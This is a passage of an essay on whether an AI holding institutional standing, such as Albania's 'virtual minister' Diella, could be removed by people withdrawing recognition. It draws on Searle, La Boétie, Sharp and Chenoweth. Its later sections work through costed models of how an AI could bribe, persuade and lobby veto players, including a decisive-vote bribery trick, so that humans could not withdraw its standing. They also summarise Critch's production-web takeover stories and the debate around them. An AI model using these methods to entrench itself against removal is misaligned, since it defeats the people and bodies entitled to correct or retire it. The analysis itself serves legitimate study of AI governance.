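# How an AI could build human support to protect its institutional standing

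## What it means for an AI to hold power by recognition

Institutional power is power that comes with a recognised position, such as the power to sign, own, command or license. Unlike force or skill, it depends on other people. A judge can send someone to prison only because clerks, police and prison officers accept that she is a judge and carry out her orders. If they all stopped accepting it, her orders would have no effect. Recognition is this continuing acceptance, willing or grudging, that someone or something holds a certain position with its rights and powers.

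AI systems have begun to take up such positions, or at least to come close to them. Employers let AI systems screen job applicants, firms authorise software agents to act in their name, and since September 2025 a chatbot has held the title of minister in Albania's government. An AI system's institutional standing is the set of recognised positions and permissions it holds at a given time. Since standing rests on acceptance, people could in principle end it by ceasing to accept it, however capable the system was. Some argue that an AI could prevent this by using persuasion, payments, shared profits, lobbying and the capture of regulators to gather so many defenders that nobody with the authority to remove it could do so. Whether that is plausible depends on what recognition is and where it comes from. The best-known account of recognition is by the American philosopher John Searle.

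### Searle's account of status functions

Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and *Making the Social World* (2010), used the term "status function" for a job that a thing or person can do only because people have given it a certain status. A banknote can buy bread because people treat it as money. A screwdriver needs no such status, because its shape is enough to turn screws. *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions* (Cunha, Hübner and de Brito, 2021) borrows the theory to design rules for software agents and states its formula as "X counts as Y in C", where X is the concrete thing, Y is the status, and C is the context in which the status holds. For example, a piece of paper (X) counts as money (Y) in a bank (C).

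For the judge, X is a particular woman, Y is the status of judge, and C is her country's legal system and, within it, the cases her court may hear. If she travels abroad, she is the same woman but can no longer sentence anyone, because the context has changed. The status is more than a title because it carries rights and duties, which Searle called deontic powers: she may pass sentence, she must hear both sides, and the police must act on her warrant. The Y in one use of the formula can also be the X in the next. Ink on paper counts as her signature, her signature on a certain form counts as a warrant, and the warrant counts as permission for the police to enter a house.

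An institution lasts only while enough people accept it, but acceptance in Searle's sense is much weaker than approval. He meant it to cover everything from enthusiasm to the resignation of people who see no way to reject the institution. A man who openly calls a court corrupt still helps to sustain it when he hires a lawyer, files his appeal by the deadline and pays the fine. Surveys of how people feel about an institution can therefore mislead about how secure it is. An AI that most people disliked could keep its standing for years if they kept complying with its decisions, and popularity alone might not give an AI any standing.

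The formula does not require X to be human. In the Albanian case, X is a program, Y is the status of minister, and C is the Albanian state. The program would produce the same outputs with or without the title, but if people accepted the title, officials and bidders would have a duty to treat some of those outputs as a minister's decisions. This status does not require legal personhood, which means that the law treats an entity as having rights and duties of its own. Banknotes, for example, have a status function but are not legal persons.

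An AI can gain standing by holding an office itself, by acting under authority that a company or public agency delegates to it, or by being a product that a great many people use.

### An AI with an office: Diella

Diella began in January 2025 as an AI assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians get state documents and services. The state's information-society agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, 2026). In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as part of his new government. He called it a "member of the Cabinet" (CP24, *Albania’s prime minister appoints an AI-generated ‘minister’ to tackle corruption*, 2025) and promised that it would make all decisions on public tenders, which would become "100-percent corruption-free" (Dawn, 2025).

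Diella's position had less legal basis than the announcement suggested. President Bajram Begaj issued two decrees that month, number 331 appointing Rama and number 333 appointing the Council of Ministers. Both also made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister of artificial intelligence, Diella". Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul those passages, arguing that the President had invented a ministerial structure that neither the constitution nor any law provided for.

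The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Its announcement, which Epoka e Re printed in *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), goes through the constitutional provisions that might have let the court hear the case. The court can review general rules, but these passages addressed only the prime minister. It can settle disputes between branches of the state over their powers, but the deputies were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one. It can also check whether a constitutional official is eligible for the post, but it found that Diella was not such an official.

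The court published its full reasoning on 9 November. According to the news site 24-ore's summary, *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the majority held that the decrees had not appointed Diella to the Council of Ministers. It described Diella as a platform that helped process public procurement data and had no legal personality or capacity to act independently. Passages of the ruling reprinted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) add that Diella was not a ministry either, since it had no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They would have ruled on the merits and struck down the contested passages of the decrees, because in their view a minister has to be a natural person who answers politically and legally for decisions. They also thought that presenting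 a program as a minister was more than a question of image.

So the decrees remain in force, but the title they mention has almost no legal content. In terms of Searle's C, the context in which a status holds, the program counts as a minister in the government's publicity and much of the press, but not in Albanian constitutional law. An undated 24-ore report, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, still uses the title when presenting a video message about a reform of centralised procurement. The script of the message credits Diella with more than 3 million interactions since its creation, over 160,000 documents with an electronic seal, and about 20,000 interactions a day in its version 4.0. These figures are large for a help desk, but they are not evidence of ministerial power. The message describes Diella's procurement task as contributing to reform, which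 is less than deciding every tender.

Diella therefore has the title of an office, but it is doubtful that it has the powers of one. The court went further and held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that the official to whom the law gives those powers remains responsible. If that principle holds, an AI in the Albanian administration can do only delegated work.

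### An AI with a mandate

A software purchasing agent places orders in the name of the firm that authorised it. It holds no office, but suppliers honour its orders because they recognise the firm. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of authority through a much older kind of agent, a broker. An owner leaves goods with the broker, who has the power to sell them. The owner may end the arrangement, and a creditor may seize the goods if the broker becomes insolvent.

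Their model tracks two things separately. One is institutional power, written pow(B, sell): does the broker hold the authority to sell? The other is ability, written can(B, sell): could the broker sell right now, given the instructions, the mandate and the goods on the shelf? They call a situation legitimate if, for every agent *a* and action *t*,

can(*a*, *t*) ⇒ *a* holds an active power that covers *t*.

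A broker can have the power to sell without the ability to do so, or the ability without the power. After the sale, the broker still has the power to sell but has no goods left. If insolvency comes before the sale, the broker loses the power, but a broker who already has instructions still has the goods and can exchange them for money. Termination by the owner works better in the model because it removes both the power and the ability.

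A software agent's ability to act depends on its means of access, such as passwords, payment credentials and connections to other programs. If a firm announces that an agent's authority has ended but forgets to revoke its credentials, the agent loses the power that came from recognition but can still act. An agent can also have abilities that nobody granted it. Marino and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign that agents with permission to use tools for one task may gain access beyond the limits their designers intended. Because that access doesn't depend on recognition, people can't stop such an agent by withdrawing recognition and have to use security measures instead.

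### An AI that is only a product

People use most AI systems without giving them an office or a significant mandate. But in *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that certain advanced systems have become "de facto centers of power", a fourth actor in society beside people, the state and enterprises. They point to systems that screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and curate information with little human involvement. Their claim is about what such systems do, and they explicitly leave aside whether an AI is conscious or a person.

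On Searle's account, much of this is influence rather than institutional power. Millions of people may follow a chatbot's advice without granting it a position, as they might follow a map. But some of the examples involve status functions. When an employer adopts the rule that a score below 60 counts as a rejection, the score has that status because the employer and its staff accept the rule, and applicants have to live with the result. A product also needs legal permission to be sold and customers' permission to enter their offices and use their records. Its standing depends a little on each of very many people, so a single decision may do less to end it than it would to end an office or a mandate.

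One system can have several kinds of standing. The assistant on e-Albania was in public use for eight months before Rama gave it a title, and it still answers questions there.

### How people can withdraw standing

Withdrawal means ending an AI's standing. It can take four forms, and different people can order each.

- Repeal removes the rule that created the position. The body that made the rule can normally do this, and so can a court with the power to annul it. The Albanian deputies tried the court and failed on jurisdiction and on their own right to bring the case, before the judges had weighed whether a program may be a minister.
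- Dismissal removes the holder and leaves the position. For human ministers in Albania the President decrees it on the prime minister's proposal, as Begaj did on 19 October 2026 when he dismissed a minister of state and moved her to another ministry, which 24-ore reported in *Adea Pirdeni emërohet në krye të Ministrisë së Administratës Publike* (2026). Diella, never having been a minister in law, seems to need no such decree. For an AI with a mandate, the firm or agency that delegated the authority can revoke it.
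- Retirement takes the system itself out of service. Its owner or operator can order this, and in Diella's case the decrees put the prime minister in charge. Courts and regulators can order it where the law gives them the power. The Constitutional Court added, as Radio Nacional reported in *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), that institutions must be able to suspend an AI system when there is a risk that somebody has manipulated or compromised its data.
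- General refusal to comply needs no order, and nobody is in a position to give one. Officials ignore the system's outputs, bidders contest them, users leave. In Searle's terms this is the most direct form, because it removes acceptance itself, but it takes many people acting at about the same time.

A private person can sometimes start one of these. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, sued the government for a million euros because she had agreed to their use only for the e-Albania assistant, not for a minister. The Tirana Administrative Court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

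Withdrawing recognition from an AI may be formally possible but have serious drawbacks, or even be politically impossible, meaning that it would benefit people overall but no body with the authority to order it can be brought to do so. Diella's survival is weak evidence of either difficulty. It survived the deputies' challenge and Bisha's request for an immediate suspension, and it kept its title in September 2026 even though, as *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026) reported, the authorities were investigating the agency that built it over alleged bid-rigging. The simplest explanation is that the prime minister, whose project it is, wants to keep it. He supplied the recognition and could probably end most of it quickly.

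Searle's theory does not settle whether every case must be like this. It makes collective acceptance the source of status, but it explains much less about why people accept one thing and not another. Cunha and colleagues note a related gap, that the origin of status functions remains partly unexplained, and they turn to the philosopher Maurizio Ferraris, who holds that written records sustain a status once people have created it. That explains how standing lasts, but not who can create the acceptance in the first place. It therefore remains open whether an AI can only draw on recognition that people hold, as Diella draws on Rama's government, or could produce recognition for itself.

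## The case that people can always withdraw recognition

People may always be able to withdraw their recognition of an AI, however it gained that recognition. This is the most reassuring position, and political writers developed it long before AI, when writing about kings and dictators who had armies and prisons. If it holds for those rulers, it should hold more easily for a program that has neither.

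### The consent theory of power

Étienne de La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (translated in 1942) is the classic statement of this case. He wrote it around 1550, as a young law student in France, to ask why a million people obey one man who is often weaker than most of them. He argued that a tyrant depends on some of his subjects to spy on and beat the others. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, because a tyrant loses his power when people stop supplying him, even if nobody fights him.

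Two centuries later, David Hume reached a similar conclusion in "Of the First Principles of Government", collected in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*. He argued that the governed always have force on their side, so rulers have only opinion to support them. He thought this was true even of rulers with soldiers, since a Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards by their opinion. The opinions that matter are that the government is useful, that the rulers have a right to power, and that people have a right to their property. Fear is secondary, because a tyrant alone could hurt only the people within his reach, and everyone else fears him because they expect others to obey him.

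The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a list that protesters could use. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, named six sources of a ruler's power:

- authority, meaning how far people accept the ruler's right to command
- human resources, the number of people who obey and help
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared ideology
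- material resources, including money, property and communications
- sanctions, the punishments available to the ruler.

All six sources of a ruler's power depend on cooperation. Even sanctions do, because police officers have to carry them out and a punishment works only if the people punished start obeying again. Sharp added that the more detailed a ruler's control becomes, the more help the ruler needs.

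### What follows for an AI

Suppose a government lets an AI approve public contracts. An approval takes effect only if an official draws up the contract, a bank transfers the money and a court enforces the terms. If they stop treating the AI's output as an approval, it has no effect. The AI depends on other people even more than La Boétie's tyrant did, since he could at least use physical force himself.

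An AI is also a newcomer. Hume thought that people become attached to any government that has lasted a long time, and even to its old names. Monarchies had centuries to build this attachment, while Diella's title dates from 2025.

Repeal and dismissal make withdrawal easier still, because they require few people. La Boétie's argument depended on a whole people changing its mind, but a parliament can repeal a law with a majority of its few hundred members, and a company's board can order a dismissal with fewer than a dozen people. Other people must carry out these decisions, but they are already used to obeying parliaments and boards.

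In its strongest form, the position is that an AI could not keep any power that rests on recognition if enough people withdrew it. This is close to true by definition, and it does not predict that people will withdraw recognition. Sharp similarly argues that a government loses its power if people refuse to cooperate "in sufficient numbers for long enough". When a revolt fails, a defender of the theory can always answer that too few people refused or that they gave up too soon. The practical question is how often enough people manage to refuse for long enough.

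### How often withdrawal has worked against human rulers

The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Chenoweth had believed in the strategic logic of armed resistance until a workshop prompted the two to test it, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019). They spent two years assembling data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They defined a campaign as a series of organised, lasting and observable events aimed at a particular target, and judged its success by comparing its demands with what it achieved.

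*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) reported that major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. The paper's explanation fits the consent theory well. More people are willing to join a campaign that does not ask them to kill. Attacks on unarmed people often turn a government's own supporters against it. Civil servants and soldiers are also more willing to defect to a movement that is not shooting at them. Hume's point about the guards applied in Serbia in 2000, for example, when security forces refused orders to fire on demonstrators.

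Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the data to 2019 and counted 628 campaigns to remove a government or win territorial independence. A campaign counted as successful if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. Among the 565 campaigns that had ended, 51 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded outright, 16 percent had limited success, and 33 percent failed. But the success rate for nonviolent campaigns fell from 65 percent in the 1990s to below 34 percent after 2010, when the rate for violent campaigns was 8 percent.

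Chenoweth found that changes in the movements explain their declining success better than changes in governments do, although some governments have shored up the support of allies and key constituencies, and many have learned to infiltrate and divide movements. At its peak, the average campaign of the 1990s involved 2.7 percent of the country's population, compared with 1.3 percent since 2010. Recent movements have also relied heavily on demonstrations and neglected general strikes and mass disobedience. On the consent theory this should matter a great deal, because a march shows that people disapprove of a ruler, but marchers who then go back to work are still cooperating.

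These figures support the claim that ordinary people can bring down rulers who have armies, but they don't give the odds of withdrawing recognition from an AI. The data cover only campaigns that had already become large and organised, so a success rate of a half or a third applies to people who had already managed to act together. It leaves out all the cases in which people wanted a ruler gone but never organised a large campaign.

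### Why people who want to withdraw may not do so

A clerk who refuses an order alone will probably lose her job, and someone else will carry out the order. If the whole office refuses, the order fails and the clerk may be safe. Each person's choice therefore depends on what she expects the others to do, which makes withdrawing recognition a coordination problem.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a simple model of this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In the model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of other people who must act before that person joins in. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees this and joins. Two people are now acting, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

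If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, the person with threshold 0 still acts. But nobody else is willing to join just one person, and only one of the 100 people acts.

Let F(*r*) be the number of people whose threshold is *r* or less. If *r* people have acted so far, F(*r*) people will be acting in the next round, and the process stops at the first point where F(*r*) = *r*. In the first crowd F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, F(2) = 3, and so on, so the process doesn't stop until *r* = 100. In the second crowd F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so it stops at 1. The average threshold is 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, so the two crowds would look almost the same in a survey of how willing people were to act.

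Granovetter's main example was a riot, but officials deciding whether to ignore an AI's rulings could face the same choice. The model assumes that people can see how many others have acted. This is plausible for officials in one building but much less so for users of a product, who may stop using it at home without anyone noticing.

People may see what others do without knowing what they think. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes preference falsification, in which people who dislike a government claim to support it because they fear the consequences of telling the truth. Everyone then underestimates how many people dislike the government. Private dislike can grow for years, and lower many people's thresholds for acting, without any outward sign. Then a small event prompts the first few people to act, and the rest follow quickly. Kuran used this to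 explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. Chenoweth makes a similar observation about Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan, which seemed immovable until protesters brought it down in 2019. Observers decided afterward that it had been weak.

People can conceal their real preferences, so an AI's support could look solid and disappear within weeks. This partly helps the consent position. But people can also keep their preferences hidden for decades, and nobody can tell from outside which will happen.

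Independent organisations make it easier for people to act together. Sharp warned that where subjects have none, a united ruling minority can deal with them one by one. He stressed the importance of families, churches, trade unions, professional bodies and local governments that can act without the ruler's permission. In Granovetter's terms, a union that votes to strike replaces thousands of separate thresholds for joining with a single decision. Parliaments and boards do the same by law. So the claim that people can withdraw recognition from an AI is most convincing where such bodies exist and do not depend on the AI.

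### Power that needs no recognition

Withdrawing recognition removes only the power that depended on it. Kőszeghy (2024) argues in *Mindless Scrolls* that software has created forms of power over people that do not depend on collective recognition. Some resemble traditional authority. For example, a content-moderation system may take away a user's right to post, and a university's software may grade professors against an ideal of good teaching. The resulting status exists in data and code, whether or not the people it affects accept it or know about it. Recognition can still make such systems more effective, because people who know how the software scores them will try to raise their scores.

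Kőszeghy thinks nudging differs in that it gains nothing from recognition. A recommendation system, for example, steers what people watch by putting some films in front of them and making others harder to find, without forbidding anything or punishing anyone. According to Kőszeghy, this works as long as users are predictable. Users who have never thought of themselves as obeying the system have no obedience to withdraw, though they can still leave the platform.

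How serious this is for the consent position depends on who holds the power. Kőszeghy leaves open whether algorithms can hold it or whether it always belongs to the people behind them. If a company holds it, people can act against the company, which does need recognition to own its servers and to trade. A court could order the company to switch off a recommendation system that no viewer had recognised. This does not work if the company no longer controls the system, or if the system has gained access that nobody gave it.

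An AI may also need fewer people than a human ruler does. In excerpts published by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016), Sharp starts from the premise that a ruler personally has no more power than any other human being, and infers that the rest must come from society. That premise may be false of an AI. Of the six sources of power Sharp lists, an AI could supply skills and knowledge itself, and copies of it could do work for which a ruler needs thousands of clerks. A strike by tax officials would stop a dictator's tax assessments, but if an AI already made the assessments, there might be no officials left to strike.

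The AI would still need banks to honour its transfers, technicians to maintain its computers and taxpayers to pay. But Stephan and Chenoweth's results depend heavily on defections by soldiers and civil servants, and each such job the AI takes over leaves one fewer person who could defect. The consent theory therefore applies well to an AI that holds office in an administration staffed by people, but less well as the AI replaces them.

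### The people who profit from a ruler

La Boétie thought people stay in subjection first of all out of habit, and not only because it has not occurred to them to stop. The first generation obeys because it has to, and later ones obey without regret because they have known nothing else. He also warned that when a nation comes to depend on someone who has served it well and rewards him with special powers, it moves him from a position where he was doing good to one where he may do harm. Albania followed the same course when it promoted Diella from help assistant to minister, although Diella gained little power from it.

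But La Boétie thought the real secret of domination was profit. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share in his plunder. Under them, six hundred more profit, and under those are six thousand, who receive provinces to govern or finances to manage. Further down, he wrote, a hundred thousand and even millions of people are tied to the tyrant in the same way. Almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would prefer to be free.

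This is hard to reconcile with the first half of his essay, where he argued that people need only wish for freedom to have it, and even said he would not urge them to act if they had to give anything up. The people on the chain would have to give up a great deal. In the threshold model they would join a revolt very late or never, and they hold the positions in government and finance where a ruler most needs cooperation.

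La Boétie answered that a tyrant's favourites made a bad bargain, because tyrants turn on their favourites and take back what they gave, and few keep their fortunes for long. That may be so, but by his own account people kept accepting the bargain.

Hume's better answer is that the hope of reward can strengthen a ruler's authority over particular people but can never create that authority among the public. People look to a magistrate for favours only if they believe he already is one or expect him to become one. Otherwise they would look to their friends. If Hume is right, an AI with no standing could not obtain it by handing out benefits alone. His argument helps much less against an AI that people have already given an office and a budget.

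## The case that an AI could manufacture and defend recognition

Once people have given an AI an office, a mandate or a budget, some of them might have a reason to defend it and some means of doing so, which would make them its constituency. Conduct that creates, enlarges or strengthens a constituency is cultivation, whether or not anyone planned it. The argument that cultivation could put an AI beyond removal has three premises and a conclusion:

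1. Recognition responds to what people believe and what they gain.
2. An AI with standing can affect both.
3. Withdrawal needs a decision by particular bodies, which have voting rules and veto points, meaning points at which someone can stop the decision.
4. So the AI does not have to win over the public. It only has to hold enough people at those points.

Hume and La Boétie would accept that recognition depends on what people believe and what they gain, but both said more about how a ruler depends on people's opinions than about how a ruler might produce them. If an AI can produce those opinions, people may never want to withdraw recognition, even though they still could.

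Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues come close to asserting that an AI can affect what people gain and believe. They credit some current systems with the ability to "structure preferences, constrain choices, and distribute resources", and they divide power in society into five kinds: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Economic power could change what people gain, and epistemic and narrative power could change what they believe. Their article is conceptual, though, and does not measure how far any system can shift opinion. An AI also needs some discretion over money, jobs or information before it can cultivate supporters on purpose. A program that scores loan applications distributes a great deal of money, but it can't reward its own supporters if the bank decides how it scores them.

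People who make this argument usually have five channels in mind, and each supports a different part of it.

- Persuasion changes what people believe about the AI and about life without it.
- Patronage changes what particular people gain, by giving them benefits in return for their political support.
- Profit-sharing also changes what people gain, but it usually reaches many more of them and asks for nothing explicit in return.
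- Lobbying takes arguments and benefits to the people who will make the decision, so it depends on the premise about voting rules and veto points.
- Regulatory capture is the state of affairs in which a regulator serves the party it regulates instead of the public. Where the regulator could have ordered the withdrawal, its capture closes that route.

The premise about formal decisions fits repeal, dismissal and retirement well, but it fits general refusal poorly because people can refuse to comply without holding a vote. To prevent general refusal, the AI would have to keep most people unwilling to refuse until many others had, so that the first few refusals did not spread.

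### What it would cost to block a withdrawal

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that 1,000 people vote on whether to end an AI's standing. Each would gain 10 from ending it, for a total of 10,000. The AI can promise payments that continue only as long as it keeps its standing.

Under majority rule, withdrawal needs 501 votes, so 500 people can block it. A voter who would lose a payment of just over 10 if the AI were removed is slightly better off keeping it, so the AI can block withdrawal for about 5,000. The vote fails even though the voters as a group would be better off removing the AI, because they would gain 10,000 and lose only about 5,000 in payments.

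In general, if withdrawal needs *q* votes out of *n*, and each voter would gain *g* from it, the AI has to pay

(*n* − *q* + 1) × *g*

and a little more. If withdrawal needs 600 votes, 401 people can block it, for about 4,010. A rule that demands a large majority for any change therefore makes the AI's position cheaper to defend.

Persuasion further reduces what the AI must pay. Suppose each person would gain 10 from withdrawal, but the AI convinces them that they would gain only 6. Under majority rule, it can then keep the support of 500 of them for just over 6 each, or about 3,000 in total. Each of the 500 is worse off, because they give up a gain of 10 for a payment of just over 6. If the AI could convince 500 people that withdrawal would harm them slightly, it would not need to pay anyone.

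In the same setting, withdrawal is costly if its supporters can still get the votes but have to give something up for them, such as money to compensate the people who would lose their payments. It is politically impossible if it would benefit the voters overall but its supporters cannot get the votes by any means open to them. A block that costs the AI 5,000 makes withdrawal only slightly costly on its own, because the 500 people who still want withdrawal could win by offering a single opponent a little money. Withdrawal becomes politically impossible if they can't make that offer, perhaps because the law forbids buying votes or because nobody is able to collect the money.

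They may not even get as far as trying. Suppose that elected representatives make the decision, and that they respond to the people who write to them, attend hearings and campaign. These things take time, so people do them only if they have a net stake above 15. Nobody acts for a gain of 10. The AI now pays 50 people 40 each. Withdrawal would cost each of them 40 and bring each of them 10, which leaves a net stake of 30, so they act. For 2,000 in all, the AI has arranged that the representatives hear from 50 people who want to keep it and from none of the 950 who would rather see it go. (Payments of just over 25 would have been enough, at a total of about 1,250.)

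| Case | People paid | Payment to each | Total paid | Net gain the voters give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 500 | just over 10 | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| 600 votes needed | 401 | just over 10 | about 4,010 | about 5,990 |
| Majority rule, perceived gain of 6 | 500 | just over 6 | about 3,000 | about 7,000 |
| People act only for a net stake above 15 | 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

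In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why so few people might decide the matter. If a large group wins something, each member benefits whether or not she helped, and her help would hardly have changed the result, so every member has a reason to leave the work to others. In a small group whose members each have a lot at stake, each member's effort makes more difference and is worth more to her. This is why a tariff can survive even if it costs shoppers far more than it earns the few firms it protects. The cut-off of 15 is a crude version of Olson's idea, because it considers only the size of a person's stake and ignores how much difference her effort would make.

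An AI that could see how people voted might not need to pay even 2,000. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently may be able to control a committee at almost no cost. Suppose the AI promises each of the 1,000 voters 0.01 for voting to keep it, plus slightly more than 10 if that vote decides the result. A voter whose vote doesn't affect the result is better off taking the 0.01, and one whose vote is decisive gets more from the AI than from withdrawal. All 1,000 therefore vote to keep the AI, so no single vote is decisive and the AI owes 10 in total.

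This trick fails if the ballot is secret, or if the voters trust one another enough to agree to vote together. Many elections and referendums use secret ballots, but members of a parliament usually vote in public, so a parliament may be easier to control this way than the electorate that chose it.

### Veto points and routes to withdrawal

Governments rarely put such a question to everyone in a single vote. A repeal might have to pass a committee of 15 and then a chamber of 100. Eight committee members can stop it, and so can 50 members of the chamber. The AI needs only one of these groups, so it would choose the committee unless committee members were much harder to win over. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is needed for a change. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number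 of veto players with differing preferences grows. This benefits an AI that already has standing, because removing that standing would require a change in policy.

But people can withdraw standing by more than one route. An AI that has blocked repeal in parliament may still lose its position if a minister dismisses it or its operator retires it. The total cost of its defence is therefore

C = Σ over routes of [ the lowest cost, among the bodies on that route, of (*n* − *q* + 1) × *p* ]

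where *p* is the price of winning over one member of a body. Adding another veto point to a route can only make the AI safer. Adding another route can only make it less safe. For Diella the sum would be small, because the prime minister could probably end most of its standing himself and so holds the main veto point alone. He could also lose an election, though, and the AI would then have to start again with his successor.

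The default outcome when nobody acts matters just as much. Suppose the AI's authority lapses every two years unless both the committee and the chamber renew it. The AI now needs eight committee members and 51 members of the chamber, while its opponents need to block renewal in only one of the two. The conclusion that the AI needs to keep only a few supporters therefore holds only if its standing continues by default. Statutes and offices normally do continue by default, but legislators can write an expiry date into a law.

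### Critch's production web

No well-known work on AI makes exactly this argument, but some come close. In March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It tells several stories in which AI destroys humanity although no single AI or person is responsible.

The main story begins with software that can do a manager's job. Companies that adopt it outcompete the others, which then have to adopt it too. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, give their workers generous retirement packages and replace them with machines, and sell people many goods at very low prices. Critch calls this network of companies the "production web". In time even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Critics also fail in court, because antitrust law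 is based on consumer welfare and consumers are doing very well. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot stop them.

In one variant, governments try harder and demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how the spending will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules too or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments find that they could do so only through a civil war against the companies "and the people depending on them to survive". Those people became a constituency, although nobody recruited them, because they bought cheap goods until they had no other supplier.

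A faster variant is even closer to the blocking model. Its main actors are programs that make business deals on their own account. One of them buys control of large property companies and builds free solar-powered homes, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. House prices fall, which hurts existing homeowners, many of whom receive free cars, yachts or new houses "to deter them from regulatory opposition". Other programs run anonymous news sites, and almost everyone reads articles that the programs selected to make the new economy look good. Some officials worry, but they act slowly because the programs seem beneficial.

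In the story, the programs give everyone something close to a share of the profits, persuade people through the news, and give homeowners special gifts. On Olson's account, homeowners are the right recipients, because each loses a lot, which makes them the group most likely to organise. Only part of the programs' power rests on acceptance. They also build well-defended factories and send armed drones to press some national leaders to sign a nuclear disarmament agreement.

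Critch used the stories to introduce what he called robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. His main example is competition to produce. Its outcome is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate or companies stop using them. If he is right, people would gain little by retiring one AI or one company, because others would take over its role. An AI's constituency could then grow without any AI trying to build it.

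The stories are thought experiments and give no evidence of how likely any of this is. One reviewer praised the post highly but complained that Critch assumed too much efficiency. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against firms that automate everything.

### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their users want), argued in the discussion of the post that its central steps were missing. The automated companies belong to shareholders, and he asked how the aim of benefiting them would disappear if each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted. An AI chief executive of this kind could explain to the board where things were heading and ask for help in avoiding it. Christiano also thought that companies would lose little by continuing to serve people. By his estimate, an investor who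 saved 95 percent of her income in a world where the average was 99 percent would still have about half her original share of the world's wealth after the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls add up: 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost nothing. In the scenario he imagined, the AI chief executive at first checks in with the board regularly. The board then notices that these meetings make the company slower than its rivals, and tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Each AI serves the people it deals with well enough that they let it keep operating, and Critch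 thought the failure was that they accepted such a low standard.

Christiano did not accept that such an AI was nearly aligned. To him, an AI that keeps a board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants was a standard example of the failure that alignment research is meant to prevent. Carl Shulman, another participant, added that the United States, its main allies and China together produce a large share of the world's output and are willing to regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their own AI advisers were honest with them, Shulman argued, these governments would hear about the danger and act. Critch still estimated at least a 10 percent chance that, within this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out against its will.

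Christiano and Critch could both accept that an AI may keep its standing by satisfying the people who could remove it, without serving them well. They disagree about where such an AI would come from and what would prevent it. Christiano would build AI systems that tell the board the truth, so that the board can order a dismissal when one is needed. Critch replies that this could fail even if the AI is honest. The boards he describes have the votes, have heard the warning, and have not been bribed or deceived, but each expects to lose to its competitors if it acts alone. In one way this obstacle is easier to remove than a bribed majority, because an agreement among the companies or a law binding all of them would be enough.

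### Barnett on what governments could reverse

Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments could still restrain the development of advanced AI if they later decided they had to. He considers an international ban on training AI systems with more than a certain amount of computing power. Such a ban differs from ending the standing of a system already in use, but some of the obstacles are the same.

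He lists 15 developments that could take the option away and rates each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. Most are technical, such as the spread of AI chips to places where nobody can track them. Two concern political support:

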